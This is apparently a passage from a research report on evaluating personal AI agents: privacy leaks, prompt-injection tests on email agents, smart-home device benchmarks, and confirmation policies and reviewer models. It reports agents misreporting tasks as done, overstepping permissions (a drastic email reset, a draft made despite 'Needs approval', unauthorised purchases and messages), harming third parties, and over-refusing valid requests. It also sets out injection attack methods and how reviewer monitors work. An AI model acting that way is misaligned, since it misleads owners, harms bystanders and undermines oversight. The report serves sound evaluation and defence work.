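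Baek and colleagues sorted the leaks into five kinds. An agent may fail to recognise sensitive data such as a password, or send something harmless in itself to the wrong audience. It may break an explicit rule about sharing. It may collect or pass on more than the task needs, for instance by attaching a whole bank statement when the plumber asked only whether the family had paid him. Or it may open records unrelated to the task. Mac's case is an example of the second kind, and arguably also of the third, since he had intended to keep the two agents apart.

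An agent that never manages to send an email cannot leak anything in one, so an incapable agent can look safe. To account for this, Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step it concerned, left it out of the safety percentage, and counted how often this happened. For example, if a task has ten safety criteria and an agent reaches only two of them and passes both, its safety score is 100%, but the count of eight inapplicable criteria shows that the score is based on only two.

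None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all 12 tasks, though this is a demanding standard because a single slip is enough to miss it. A more informative finding is that agents often completed a task but looked at information they did not need or sent data to the wrong people. An owner who saw only the finished task would not have noticed these problems.

The method has weaknesses, some of which the institutes found themselves. Some agents behaved as though they recognised the simulation, the model playing the user sometimes took over the agent's role, and the grading model did not always interpret criteria as a person would. In addition, most of the tasks were office work. An office can write down who may see a personnel file, and the study used written data-handling guidelines in its scoring. Families rarely write down which relatives know about a diagnosis or a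 debt, so a test for personal agents would have to check whether the agent asks who knows.

### Requests from people who are not the owner

An agent that answers email also has to work out whose requests to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied this in February 2026 with live agents rather than a scripted test. They set up OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with their own email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents over two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the agents.

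The participants found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities and spread unsafe practices to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but after she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole local email setup, which it described as a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash lost access to its mail in the reset and never properly verified that the secret was gone. A test that checked only whether the agent asked for confirmation before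 a drastic step would have passed Ash, even though the person it asked had no authority over the account.

A second failure occurred without a hostile participant. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered because the team hadn't specified when an email counted as finished. After several days of adjustments, the team restricted it to unread emails. In a household, this restriction would make the agent skip any message the owner had opened on her phone and left for it to handle.

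Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their results give no failure rates. Their setup also made failures easier, because agents had unrestricted access to their own machines and could rewrite their own instructions. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to the channels they use. The second part is hard to follow with an ordinary inbox, because strangers can write to it. The study provides less evidence about unattended work, since people prompted most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them act alone.

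### Tests of prompt injection

Prompt injection has been measured better than the other email failures, because a tester can plant an attack and check whether the agent followed it. Several of the measurements come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model behind dots and has an appendix on dots. OpenAI generated many of its attacks with GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models. For an outside comparison, it used 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems withstand manipulation. The baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same figure as the system card for Sol on OpenAI's internal test. The last row below comes from a public challenge, described by Willison (2026), in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent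 and tried to make it reveal a secret.

| Test | Source of the attacks | System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in outside content | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77%, averaged per query |
| Same test | GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21%, averaged per query |
| Coding, tools and computer use | Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Same test | Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
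| Mixed inbox of 500 emails | GPT-Red | Dots | None in 100 rollouts |
| One email, repeatedly refined | GPT-Red | Dots | None in 2,638 attempts |
| Public email challenge | Volunteers | OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | None in about 6,000 attempts |

Gray Swan's percentages are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, averaged over the scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. But the same average could come from a few scenarios in which the attack nearly always works and many in which it never does. The difference matters to an owner because criminals can reuse an attack that works nearly every time. Fifteen attempts is also a modest number, since an attacker can send more emails for almost nothing.

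The email test of dots came closest to a personal agent's situation. In each rollout, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attack emails. The attacks used realistic sender names and tried to get the dot to disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks among the 16,600 sent over 100 rollouts, but with that number of rollouts, the true success rate could still be up to about 3% per rollout. In the records that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

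An inbox in which a third of the mail is hostile may be easier to defend than one with a single bad email among thousands, because the agent may notice that it is under attack. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the organiser's account of the public challenge, reports that around the 500th email the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. OpenAI's other email test avoids that clue because each email went to a dot that had not seen the earlier versions. GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote each email in response to what the previous dot did. The 2,638 attempts therefore belonged to 100 chains of related emails, and they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks.

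The table does not show that dots have solved a problem that Astra still has. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so dots may resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than an unfamiliar one. Gray Swan's attacks did not come from GPT-Red, but they covered coding and computer use as well as tools, and OpenAI did not report results for them on the dots harness. Running Gray Swan's attacks against a dot with a realistic inbox would help show whether dots resist attacks better than Astra in general or only resist a familiar style.

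OpenAI's internal and external red teams tested dots by posing as coworkers, shops and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and generally did not send data to outside addresses. But the testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation, which led OpenAI to change the rules on asking for confirmation. OpenAI says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, and that the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. Telling an agent to handle everything and never bother you is a very permissive instruction, and a natural one to give a personal agent. OpenAI retested some cases in which the user had told a dot never to ask, and reports that the new rules mitigated the problems in those cases.

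Some of the strangers who write to an agent will be other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions, and dots never engaged.

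A failed attack can still harm the owner. In the public challenge, the flood of email led Google to suspend the agent's account, which took three days to restore. After a few hundred attacks, the agent also began skipping emails as probable injection attempts. An agent that ignored all its email would resist every malicious message but be useless to its owner, so a test should report how many harmless emails the agent handled correctly as well as how many attacks it resisted.

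### The people who receive the messages

OpenAI uses simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources to measure how often agents communicate externally without permission. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With written rules on when to ask the user, the rates were 1.4% and 8.4%. Authorised messages can also cause several kinds of problems for the people who receive them, which these rates do not measure.

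Accuracy is the easiest to test. The tester lists every factual claim and promise in the outgoing message and compares each with the records the agent had. "We paid you on the 3rd" needs a matching payment, and "Thursday at three suits us" needs a free slot in the calendar. The false tip would have failed this test because nothing on the page supported a sighting. The test should also cover how the agent reads replies. Dinesh said that Muse needed a clear yes or no from the parents at her son's party and could not interpret "Oh great, see you there." A test in which simulated guests always answer "yes" would miss this problem.

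Tone is harder to evaluate, because wording that suits a message to a landlord can hurt a sister. A grading model with a rubric can catch insults and misplaced jokes, but it lacks information about how two people usually talk to each other. A tester could show volunteers messages the agent drafted to their friends and ask whether they would have sent them. This would be slow and expensive, and volunteers would have to share real correspondence.

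To test whether an agent respects recipients' consent, a tester can at least check whether it admits to being an agent when asked, and whether it stops writing to a recipient who says he would rather deal with the owner. There is also a reasonable case for labelling every message an agent writes as written by an agent. For example, a plumber who knows that software proposed the time can ask for confirmation before turning down other work. But some recipients might ignore labelled messages, and people already use assistants and templates without announcing it. The case for a label is stronger when the agent sends a message the owner hasn't read.

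The number of messages matters because writing to 40 plumbers takes an agent little more effort than writing to four. The family gets a better price, but 39 plumbers may have prepared quotes for nothing. No single message is wrong, so a grader that checks them one at a time would pass them all. A better test counts how many people the agent contacts for each task and how many messages each person gets. These counts would also have exposed the repeated replies in Agents of Chaos.

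An agent can also directly harm people it never contacts. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) mentions an agent that got a stranger removed from a gym waitlist. The agent's user would count that as a success, and so would a grader that checked only whether the user got a place. The stranger would probably never learn why she had lost hers. Users can complain to the developer, as Stanton did, but people who don't know an agent was involved have no reason to. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them.

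A tester could give each simulated recipient a small record of money, appointments, places in queues and private information, and compare the records before and after the run. In the waitlist case, the grader would see that the user had gained a place and someone else had lost one. To decide whether the agent had followed the gym's normal rules or got around them, the grader would need those rules as well as the user's request.

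## Operating devices in the home

Most mistakes with home devices are easy to reverse. If an agent turns on the wrong lamp, someone can turn it off. But if it unlocks a door at noon, the door may stay unlocked until the family gets home, and an oven it turns on can start a fire before anyone looks at a log.

### From request to device

Suppose a mother messages the family's agent from work: "Warm up the bedroom, and turn the heating off at eleven." The agent has to interpret the request, identify the right heater, read its current state, send the commands, confirm that they worked and schedule the heating to turn off at eleven.

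Many requests are vaguer than this one. Someone who says "It feels sticky in here" probably wants the dehumidifier on. Agents seem to have less trouble understanding such hints than acting on them. In *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated home for testing agents and examined 28 indirect requests that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to carry out. The model misread what the user wanted in only three of them. In 20, it operated the wrong device, sent a wrong command or skipped a required step.

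Choosing the right device is difficult because a house may have two bedrooms and a dozen lamps. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) splits each command into four parts. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness and the value is 50. Even before pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer resources to run, the models in the study were weakest at choosing the device. Sometimes the right device doesn't exist. When a user asked for a warmer kitchen and the kitchen had no heat pump, GPT-4.1 ran the living room heat pump instead of explaining the problem.

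An agent that has found the device can still misread its state. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28 and set it to 20 instead of 25. In another case, the model refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off.

An agent also has to send commands in the right order. In SimuHome, it must switch an air purifier on before it can set the fan speed. If it tries to set the speed first, it gets an error message and can try again.

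After a device accepts a command, the agent still has to confirm the result, and it can check too early because bedrooms take time to warm up and some lamps brighten gradually. A grader can also check too early. In tests by Seo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 tended to set lights to fade over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The grader checked the brightness at once and counted unfinished fades as failures, though few families would have. When the researchers allowed a three-second delay, the model's success rate on indirect requests rose from 44% to 62%.

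### Commands that run later

An immediate command runs while the model is still working on the request, so the model receives any error. The home's control software stores a scheduled command, such as turning the heating off at eleven, and may run it hours later without calling the model again.

A standing automation performs an action each time a trigger occurs, such as a set time or a sensor reading, and repeats until someone deletes it. For example, a family might want the bedroom heated to 20 °C every weekday at five in the afternoon. If the agent enters five in the morning by mistake, the heating may come on at the wrong time about 20 times in a month. Even a correct automation can become wrong when circumstances change, as when the family goes on holiday and the heating keeps warming an empty house.

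Automations can also conflict. One rule might open the windows when the air is stale, and another might turn up the heating whenever the room cools, so each makes the other run more often. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model finds conflicts of this general kind, explains them and proposes repairs, but can change a rule only with the user's approval.

### The SimuHome experiments

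SimuHome follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and operate. It has 17 types of device, from lamps to washing machines, and tracks each room's temperature, humidity, brightness and air quality in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step it adds the effects of all running devices to the temperature T, then moves the result slightly towards the room's resting temperature b:

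T_new = T + α × Δt × (b − T)

Here Δt is the length of the step, and α sets how fast the room drifts back. At the default α of 0.0002 per second, a room with its heating off loses half its extra warmth in about 58 minutes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude model of a house, but it makes an agent deal with changes that take time. The simulator can also use simulated time to test tonight's schedule immediately.

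The benchmark has 600 episodes. Six kinds of request each come in a possible and an impossible version, which makes twelve categories of 50 episodes. In an impossible request, the user might name a device that isn't there, or ask for the laundry to be done by 5:30 when the washer won't finish until 6:00. For possible requests that change something, the simulator compares the final state of the relevant devices or rooms with the goal. It also checks that the agent looked up the necessary information first, so a lucky guess fails. A second model grades the answers to questions and the responses to impossible requests.

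Seo and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1, the strongest model that did not reason at length before acting, and GPT-5.1, which did.

| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Indirect request | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Direct command | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
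| Action at a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Action tied to another device finishing | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| Two or more devices coordinated | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 episodes per category, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so GPT-5.1's 60% and 72% on the two simpler kinds of schedule may not reflect a real difference. The gap between 86% on direct commands and 56% on coordinated devices is too large to be due to chance.

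Much of that gap comes from a difference in feedback. In more than 40% of the successful direct-command episodes that Seo and colleagues analysed, the agent first sent an invalid command and then corrected it after an error message. The scheduling tool confirms that it has stored the plan, but it doesn't check the commands, because the state of the home may change before they run. The agent also gets no error if a command fails when it runs.

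Feedback explains only some of the failures. Of GPT-4.1's 85 failures on possible schedules, 34 were device-control errors, which error messages often help agents fix. Another 21 were mistakes about time, such as miscalculating when a dishwasher would finish. Most of these came from requests to coordinate devices.

In two follow-up experiments, GPT-4.1 could repair most of its failed schedules when told about the failures but rarely noticed them itself. In the first, the simulator woke the model every five minutes up to the scheduled time and prompted it to review its plan and the state of the home. The model repaired only 7 of the 85 failed schedules. In the second, a simulated user told the model that the device was not in the expected state, and it repaired 52.

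A real home has no simulated user who knows the right answer and is always watching. The notice also arrives only after the schedule has failed, which is fine for a lamp but may be too late for a heater left on overnight. Seo and colleagues suggest that agents first rehearse their schedules in a fast simulation. The rehearsal should catch a command to a fan that is switched off, if the simulation matches the house.

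Other remedies helped less. Training two smaller models on 204 successful runs made them better at turning down impossible requests but did not improve their coordination of devices. Longer reasoning helped more, but GPT-5.1 took an average of 135 seconds to schedule an action around another device, which Seo and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use. A delay of about two minutes seems acceptable, though, when the action isn't due until eleven that night.

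None of the 18 models came out in 2026, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. But even with a stronger model, the scheduling tool would still confirm only that it had stored the plan.

### What the other tests grade

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. Some tasks involve standing automations, such as starting the vacuum cleaner every day at two if the kitchen is above 35 °C. The grader checks the trigger and the action separately, so an agent that sets the right temperature at the wrong hour fails.

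It also checks that every device outside the request stays unchanged. SimuHome compares only the devices and rooms relevant to the goal, so an agent that dimmed the right lamp could still pass if it also raised the freezer's temperature, which may cost money in an unattended home.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average on SMH-Bench, at 85.2%, but no model scored above 70.7% on automations. SMH-Bench tested each of the 13 models twice, once with a summary of the home and once with tools for inspecting and operating it. The tools generally helped with ambiguous requests, but seven models scored lower on automations when they had them. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 65.3% without tools and 49.3% with them. This fits the SimuHome result, since an agent can learn little about whether a rule will work next week by inspecting the home now.

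HomeBench is older and simpler. It has more than 170,000 instructions for 100 virtual homes, and its grader checks a model's commands against a reference list, so formatting mistakes count as errors. In one example, GPT-4o chose the right device and setting but was marked wrong for putting quotation marks around the setting. Formatting mistakes like this appeared in about a third of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed.

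The hardest practical category in HomeBench mixes valid and invalid instructions in one request. The best model, o3-mini, carried out only 38.49% of these requests completely, although its F1 score was about 86%. F1 combines precision (P, the share of the model's commands that were correct) and recall (R, the share of required commands that it produced) as 2PR/(P + R). The two results are compatible because a mixed request involves about six operations, and an agent that gets each one right 86% of the time gets all six right about 40% of the time. All six need to be right when, for example, a family asks an agent to close up the house before a holiday.

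An unattended agent has to notice a problem in the home before it can fix it. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. The model receives either a snapshot of 62 devices or a timed sequence of device changes, and must identify any abnormal device and explain the problem. Examples include a heater and an air conditioner running together, and a door unlocked while the owner is away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66.1% accuracy on snapshots and 57.8% on sequences. Most of the problems were made by editing normal records, and newer Claude models have since come out.

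| Test | What the grader compares | Would it catch a change to an unrelated device? | Later or repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimuHome | Final state of the relevant devices and rooms, or the agent's answer | Not normally | Schedules for a set time |
| SMH-Bench | Final state, automation rules, or the agent's answer | Yes | Schedules and standing automations |
| HomeBench | Written commands against a reference list | Only as an extra command, which lowers F1 | None |
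| SmartBench | The abnormal devices and the explanation | The model changes nothing | None, though it reads past sequences |

### Ranking devices by harm

These scores treat a lamp and a lock alike. A rough ranking by possible harm looks like this, from least to most serious:

| Device | Possible mistake in an empty or sleeping house | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Stays on all day | A slightly higher electricity bill |
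| Thermostat | Turns the heating off during a hard frost | Burst pipes, or danger to a frail resident |
| Oven | Switches on with something left inside | A fire |
| Lock | Opens the front door, or locks a child out | A burglary, or a child in the cold |
| Alarm | Switches off | Nobody learns of the fire or the burglary |

The order of the last three is debatable, since a fire can kill and most unlocked doors cause no harm. The alarm comes last because switching it off removes protection against the other failures. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) uses simpler categories, putting unlocking a door under "physical security" and both lights and thermostats under "device control". Treating the door separately makes sense, but changing a thermostat in winter calls for more caution than switching a lamp on or off.

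Suppose a test has 100 commands: 80 for lamps, 15 for thermostats and five for ovens, locks and alarms. An agent that fails only on five lamp commands scores 95%, and so does one that fails only on the five commands for ovens, locks and alarms, which are the dangerous devices. Real use is probably just as lopsided, because people adjust lights far more often than they disarm alarms, so even a representative sample of commands would reveal little about how an agent handles the alarm. A useful report would give a separate failure rate for each type of device, with enough lock and alarm commands to make those rates meaningful. SimuHome can't provide rates for ovens, locks or alarms because its 17 device types include none of them. SMH-Bench includes locks and ovens, but its headline results group tasks by the skill they need, so a reader can't tell from them how often an agent left a door open.

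An average also mixes failures to act with wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues found that one heavily pruned model correctly withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of the requests it should have carried out. It would look very safe on a test that included only impossible requests. An agent that rightly refuses to unlock a door for a stranger can still put people in danger by refusing to turn off a stove.

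Speed can matter as much as accuracy. In one simulated task in *HomeLoop* (2026), the agent has 170 seconds after a smoke alarm to switch off the stove before an overheating pan ignites. GPT-5.1 averaged 79 seconds on direct commands in SimuHome, nearly half that time, and an agent that wakes once an hour could miss the emergency. The agent also has to find out what set off the alarm, because HomeLoop uses the same alarm to start four tasks, each with a different cause that needs its own response.

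### Recovering from failures

Homes also lose power, sensors disagree, and updates break things. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested how well agents respond to such failures. They wrote 50 test cases with the help of Claude Opus 4.7 and checked each one by hand. The cases cover ten kinds of trouble, including power cuts, automations that stop halfway and threats to life. They kept 25 cases for the final test and ran six models in four ways, from a single attempt to a loop in which the agent reviews its own mistakes.

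On the failure cases, F1 scores ranged from about 33% to 49%, while most of the same models scored between 77% and 90% on the mixed requests from HomeBench. The low scores may partly reflect the grading, which compares commands with one reference answer even though a power cut can have several sensible responses. The study concludes that agents working in a loop did better on failures than models making one attempt, but this is doubtful because the margins of error are mostly eight to ten points and the results overlap. The 25 cases cover ten kinds of trouble, so the score for threats to life can be based on only a few examples.

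Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez then connected agents to a live installation of Home Assistant, widely used open-source software for running a smart home. The installation included both real devices, such as a smart light, and dummy devices. To limit the risk, the researchers left out all critical devices, restricted the agent's tools and gave it a temporary access token they could revoke. The agent switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked for information from a restricted part of the system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but failed.

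Leaving out the critical devices was sensible, and a family trying its first agent could do the same. As a result, though, the live trial provides no evidence about locks, ovens or alarms. A later trial could include a real lock on a door that doesn't secure anything.

### People who did not choose the agent

A personal agent acts for one person, but its actions affect everyone in the house, including partners, lodgers and visitors who may never have agreed to its use. If the owner is away and tells the agent to turn everything off, a visiting grandmother asleep upstairs loses her heating. The agent can also harm residents without changing any device's settings, by helping the owner monitor them. If it has access to a camera or presence sensor, the owner could ask it when a partner came home and who was with her.

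Tests have only begun to cover how agents operate devices in the home. *PromptShield Home* (2026) has 19 scenarios, which researchers acted out and recorded in a home. Seven involve speech that was not meant for the agent, such as someone talking to herself, and the right response is to do nothing. Only one involves residents who want different things. In that scenario, the agent passes if it blocks the action or asks the user, but asking the user settles the dispute in favour of whoever owns the account.

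*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether a model can resolve conflicting instructions by recognising each person's role and authority. This suits an office with a manager better than a home, where two adults usually have an equal say over the thermostat and a child may control her own bedside lamp but not the front door. A household test would need to specify who is at home and what each person wants, then check how the agent's actions affected each of them.

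Residents may also have their own agents, and one could turn the heating down at ten while another turns it back up. *HearthNet* (2026) points out that an agent in common software frameworks has no built-in way to verify that another agent has already operated a device. It proposes a shared record of the home's state and a separate permission for each action. Its tests covered lights, speakers, a camera and a television, but again no lock or heater.

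### Evidence of real harm

There is little evidence that unattended AI control of home devices has caused real harm. None of these smart-home studies documents an actual fire, injury or break-in caused by an agent. The hazards they examine are simulated, staged or hypothetical. The best-documented personal-agent failures of 2026 involved purchases, emails and private information.

This may mean that such accidents are rare, or that few people have given an agent control of an oven or a front door. As with mistaken payments, some accidents may also go unrecognised, since a family that finds the front door unlocked will probably assume the last person to leave forgot to lock it.

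## When the agent must ask first

Developers sort an agent's actions into three groups: those it may take alone, those it must ask the user about first, and those it must refuse even when the user wants them. An agent that never asked could misread something and make a payment or send an email by mistake. But if it asked about everything, it would be useless to someone who is out all day.

### Sorting the actions

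ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, operated a browser on a remote computer and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, requested permission before "actions of consequence". It could compare prices without asking, but it had to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds that it should refuse some tasks outright, including gambling and transfers between financial accounts. Even after training, the agent refused only 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers in tests, while two versions of its predecessor, Operator, refused 92% and 98%.

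A developer needs to look at more than a tool's name to decide which group an action belongs in. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) classifies tools by what they do, how sensitive their data is, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. Reading a bank statement changes nothing but exposes private information, so a rule that covered only changes would allow it. Whether the user can reverse the action also matters, because the same command can delete a duplicate photo or the only copy of a tax return.

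Which group an action belongs to can depend on the user's request. Paying an $84 electricity bill is improper if the user asked only for a record of it, but routine if she has told the agent to pay that company every month. A developer can't know in advance what each user has authorised, so the agent has to work it out, and many of the mistakes in the tests come from that step.

### Permission, policy and reviewer

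Three kinds of control can stop an unauthorised payment, and product descriptions often blur them together.

| Control | What it is | What happens to the $84 payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical permission | A limit built into an account, tool or harness | The bank connection has no payment command, so the agent cannot pay | It allows unwanted uses of any tool the agent does have |
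| Confirmation policy | Written rules in the model's instructions | The agent stops and asks the user | The model overlooks or misreads the rule |
| Reviewer model | A second model that checks proposed actions | The harness holds the payment until the reviewer allows or blocks it | The reviewer misjudges the action or never receives it |

A technical permission limits the agent regardless of what the model has read or forgotten, while a confirmation policy works only if the model follows it. Summer Yue's inbox is an example of what can happen when it doesn't. But permissions are crude, and an agent allowed to send email can write to the user's employer as well as to the plumber. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within every permission.

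OpenAI introduced a reviewer model called Auto-review in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval for certain actions outside it. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers those requests instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same size and the same actions still need approval.

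Users can't always tell which control they are relying on. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted Claude to ask every time had no way to require it.

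Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, or to approve or deny what the agent did there. The agent opened Gmail without approval, which ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's launch promise, which covered consequential actions and relied on the model to ask, whereas Michael and Roesner were looking for a rule that the user could set.

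They also reviewed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Some demanded little effort from users, some defined their rules formally, and some enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully did all three. The commercial agents mostly either asked the user questions constantly or used a reviewer model that the user could barely see or control.

### A user who is watching and one who is away

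Confirmation recall measures how often an agent asks for approval when it needs to. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% overall, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% scored by the two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. For the most serious actions, the agent asked in 100% of cases before completing a financial transaction or changing a document's permissions, and in 99.9% before sending a high-stakes message.

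OpenAI does not report how many cases these percentages are based on, so it is unclear how reliable the 100% figure is. Recall also does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be impractical to use.

ChatGPT agent had a second safeguard, which OpenAI called Watch Mode. When the agent was using its visual browser in a sensitive place, such as a bank or email account, Watch Mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. A user who was watching had a chance to notice a purchase that the agent had failed to ask about. The 2025 scores therefore describe a product designed for use with the user present during the riskiest work.

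Dots work while the user is away, so pausing whenever she isn't watching would defeat their purpose. Failing to ask a necessary question is more serious when nobody is there to notice. A dot can text its user a question, but she may not answer for hours. A test for this kind of agent should therefore include users who reply late or never reply. If the user doesn't answer a question about a payment, the agent should not make the payment. It should keep the question open and continue with other work, without treating her silence or an approaching due date as consent.

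OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots to account for this way of working. The dots harness also ranks this policy higher among the model's instructions than the Codex harness ranks its own confirmation policy.

### Astra with and without its policy

OpenAI also counted other unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and disclosures of data, in the simulated workplaces where it measured unauthorised messages. It ran the test with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The results, published on 3 September 2026, give some idea of how much such a policy affects these outcomes. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

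| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

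OpenAI warns that it deliberately made the tasks adversarial, although each can be completed safely. The 4.3% figure for transactions is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would make unauthorised purchases in ordinary jobs.

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths and Astra's by a little over a third. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra may already do most of what the policy requires. A written rule may also be unable to prevent the remaining failures. If a model wrongly treats a purchase as approved by the user, an instruction to get approval won't stop it.

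Chance could explain Astra's small overall drop from 3.4% to 3.0% and the slight rise in misdirected data, since the published table has no task counts or margins of error. Chance is much less likely to explain the large drops for Sol.

Since the policy is on by default, users would see unauthorised transactions fall from 7.4% with Sol to 4.3% with Astra. This is a far smaller drop than the one without the policy, from 38.0% to 6.8%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, says only that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, without separating the results with and without the policy.

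The table also omits how often each model asked and how many tasks it finished, so a model could have lowered its rates by asking about everything or by giving up early.

OpenAI later ran a harder version of the test on dots and found severe misalignment in 0.84% of cases, slightly less than for the same model in Codex. The 0.84% isn't comparable with the 3.0% because it counts only severe outcomes and comes from a different selection of tasks. The two products had different policies, policy priorities and harnesses, so we can't tell from the test which of these mattered.

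### What a reviewer model catches

One weakness of confirmation policies is that the model doing the job also decides whether to interrupt it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that a model trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. A reviewer model addresses this weakness because it only decides whether a proposed action should run.

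In an example of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but they went to Auto-review's reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agents found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. These counts measure how much Auto-review reduces interruptions, but not whether the 713 approvals were right.

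Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by irreversibly deleting something or transferring data the user hadn't meant to share. The reviewer denied the action in 90.3% of them.

For dots, OpenAI added instructions to the reviewer's policy and built a new test. OpenAI took runs from its employees' dots, removed identifying details, and had Astra edit them so that one action became improper. Astra might delete the sentence in which an employee gave permission, or make the agent send a message nobody had approved. OpenAI made 30 cases in each of six categories. Five cover kinds of harm: disclosing data, destroying it, committing money, misusing access and sending unauthorised messages. In the sixth, the agent misjudges whether the user has authorised an action that then causes one of those harms.

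OpenAI reports that the reviewer generally did well but had somewhat weaker recall where authorisation was ambiguous. The cases were deliberately difficult and often borderline, so OpenAI doesn't expect any reviewer to reach 100%. There were also only thirty cases, so a reviewer that caught 27 of them would score 90%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how often the reviewer would deny ordinary work. These requests had no answer key, so the test couldn't show which denials were mistakes. A household's requests would also involve more shopping and family matters than these did, and probably fewer written records of who had agreed to what.

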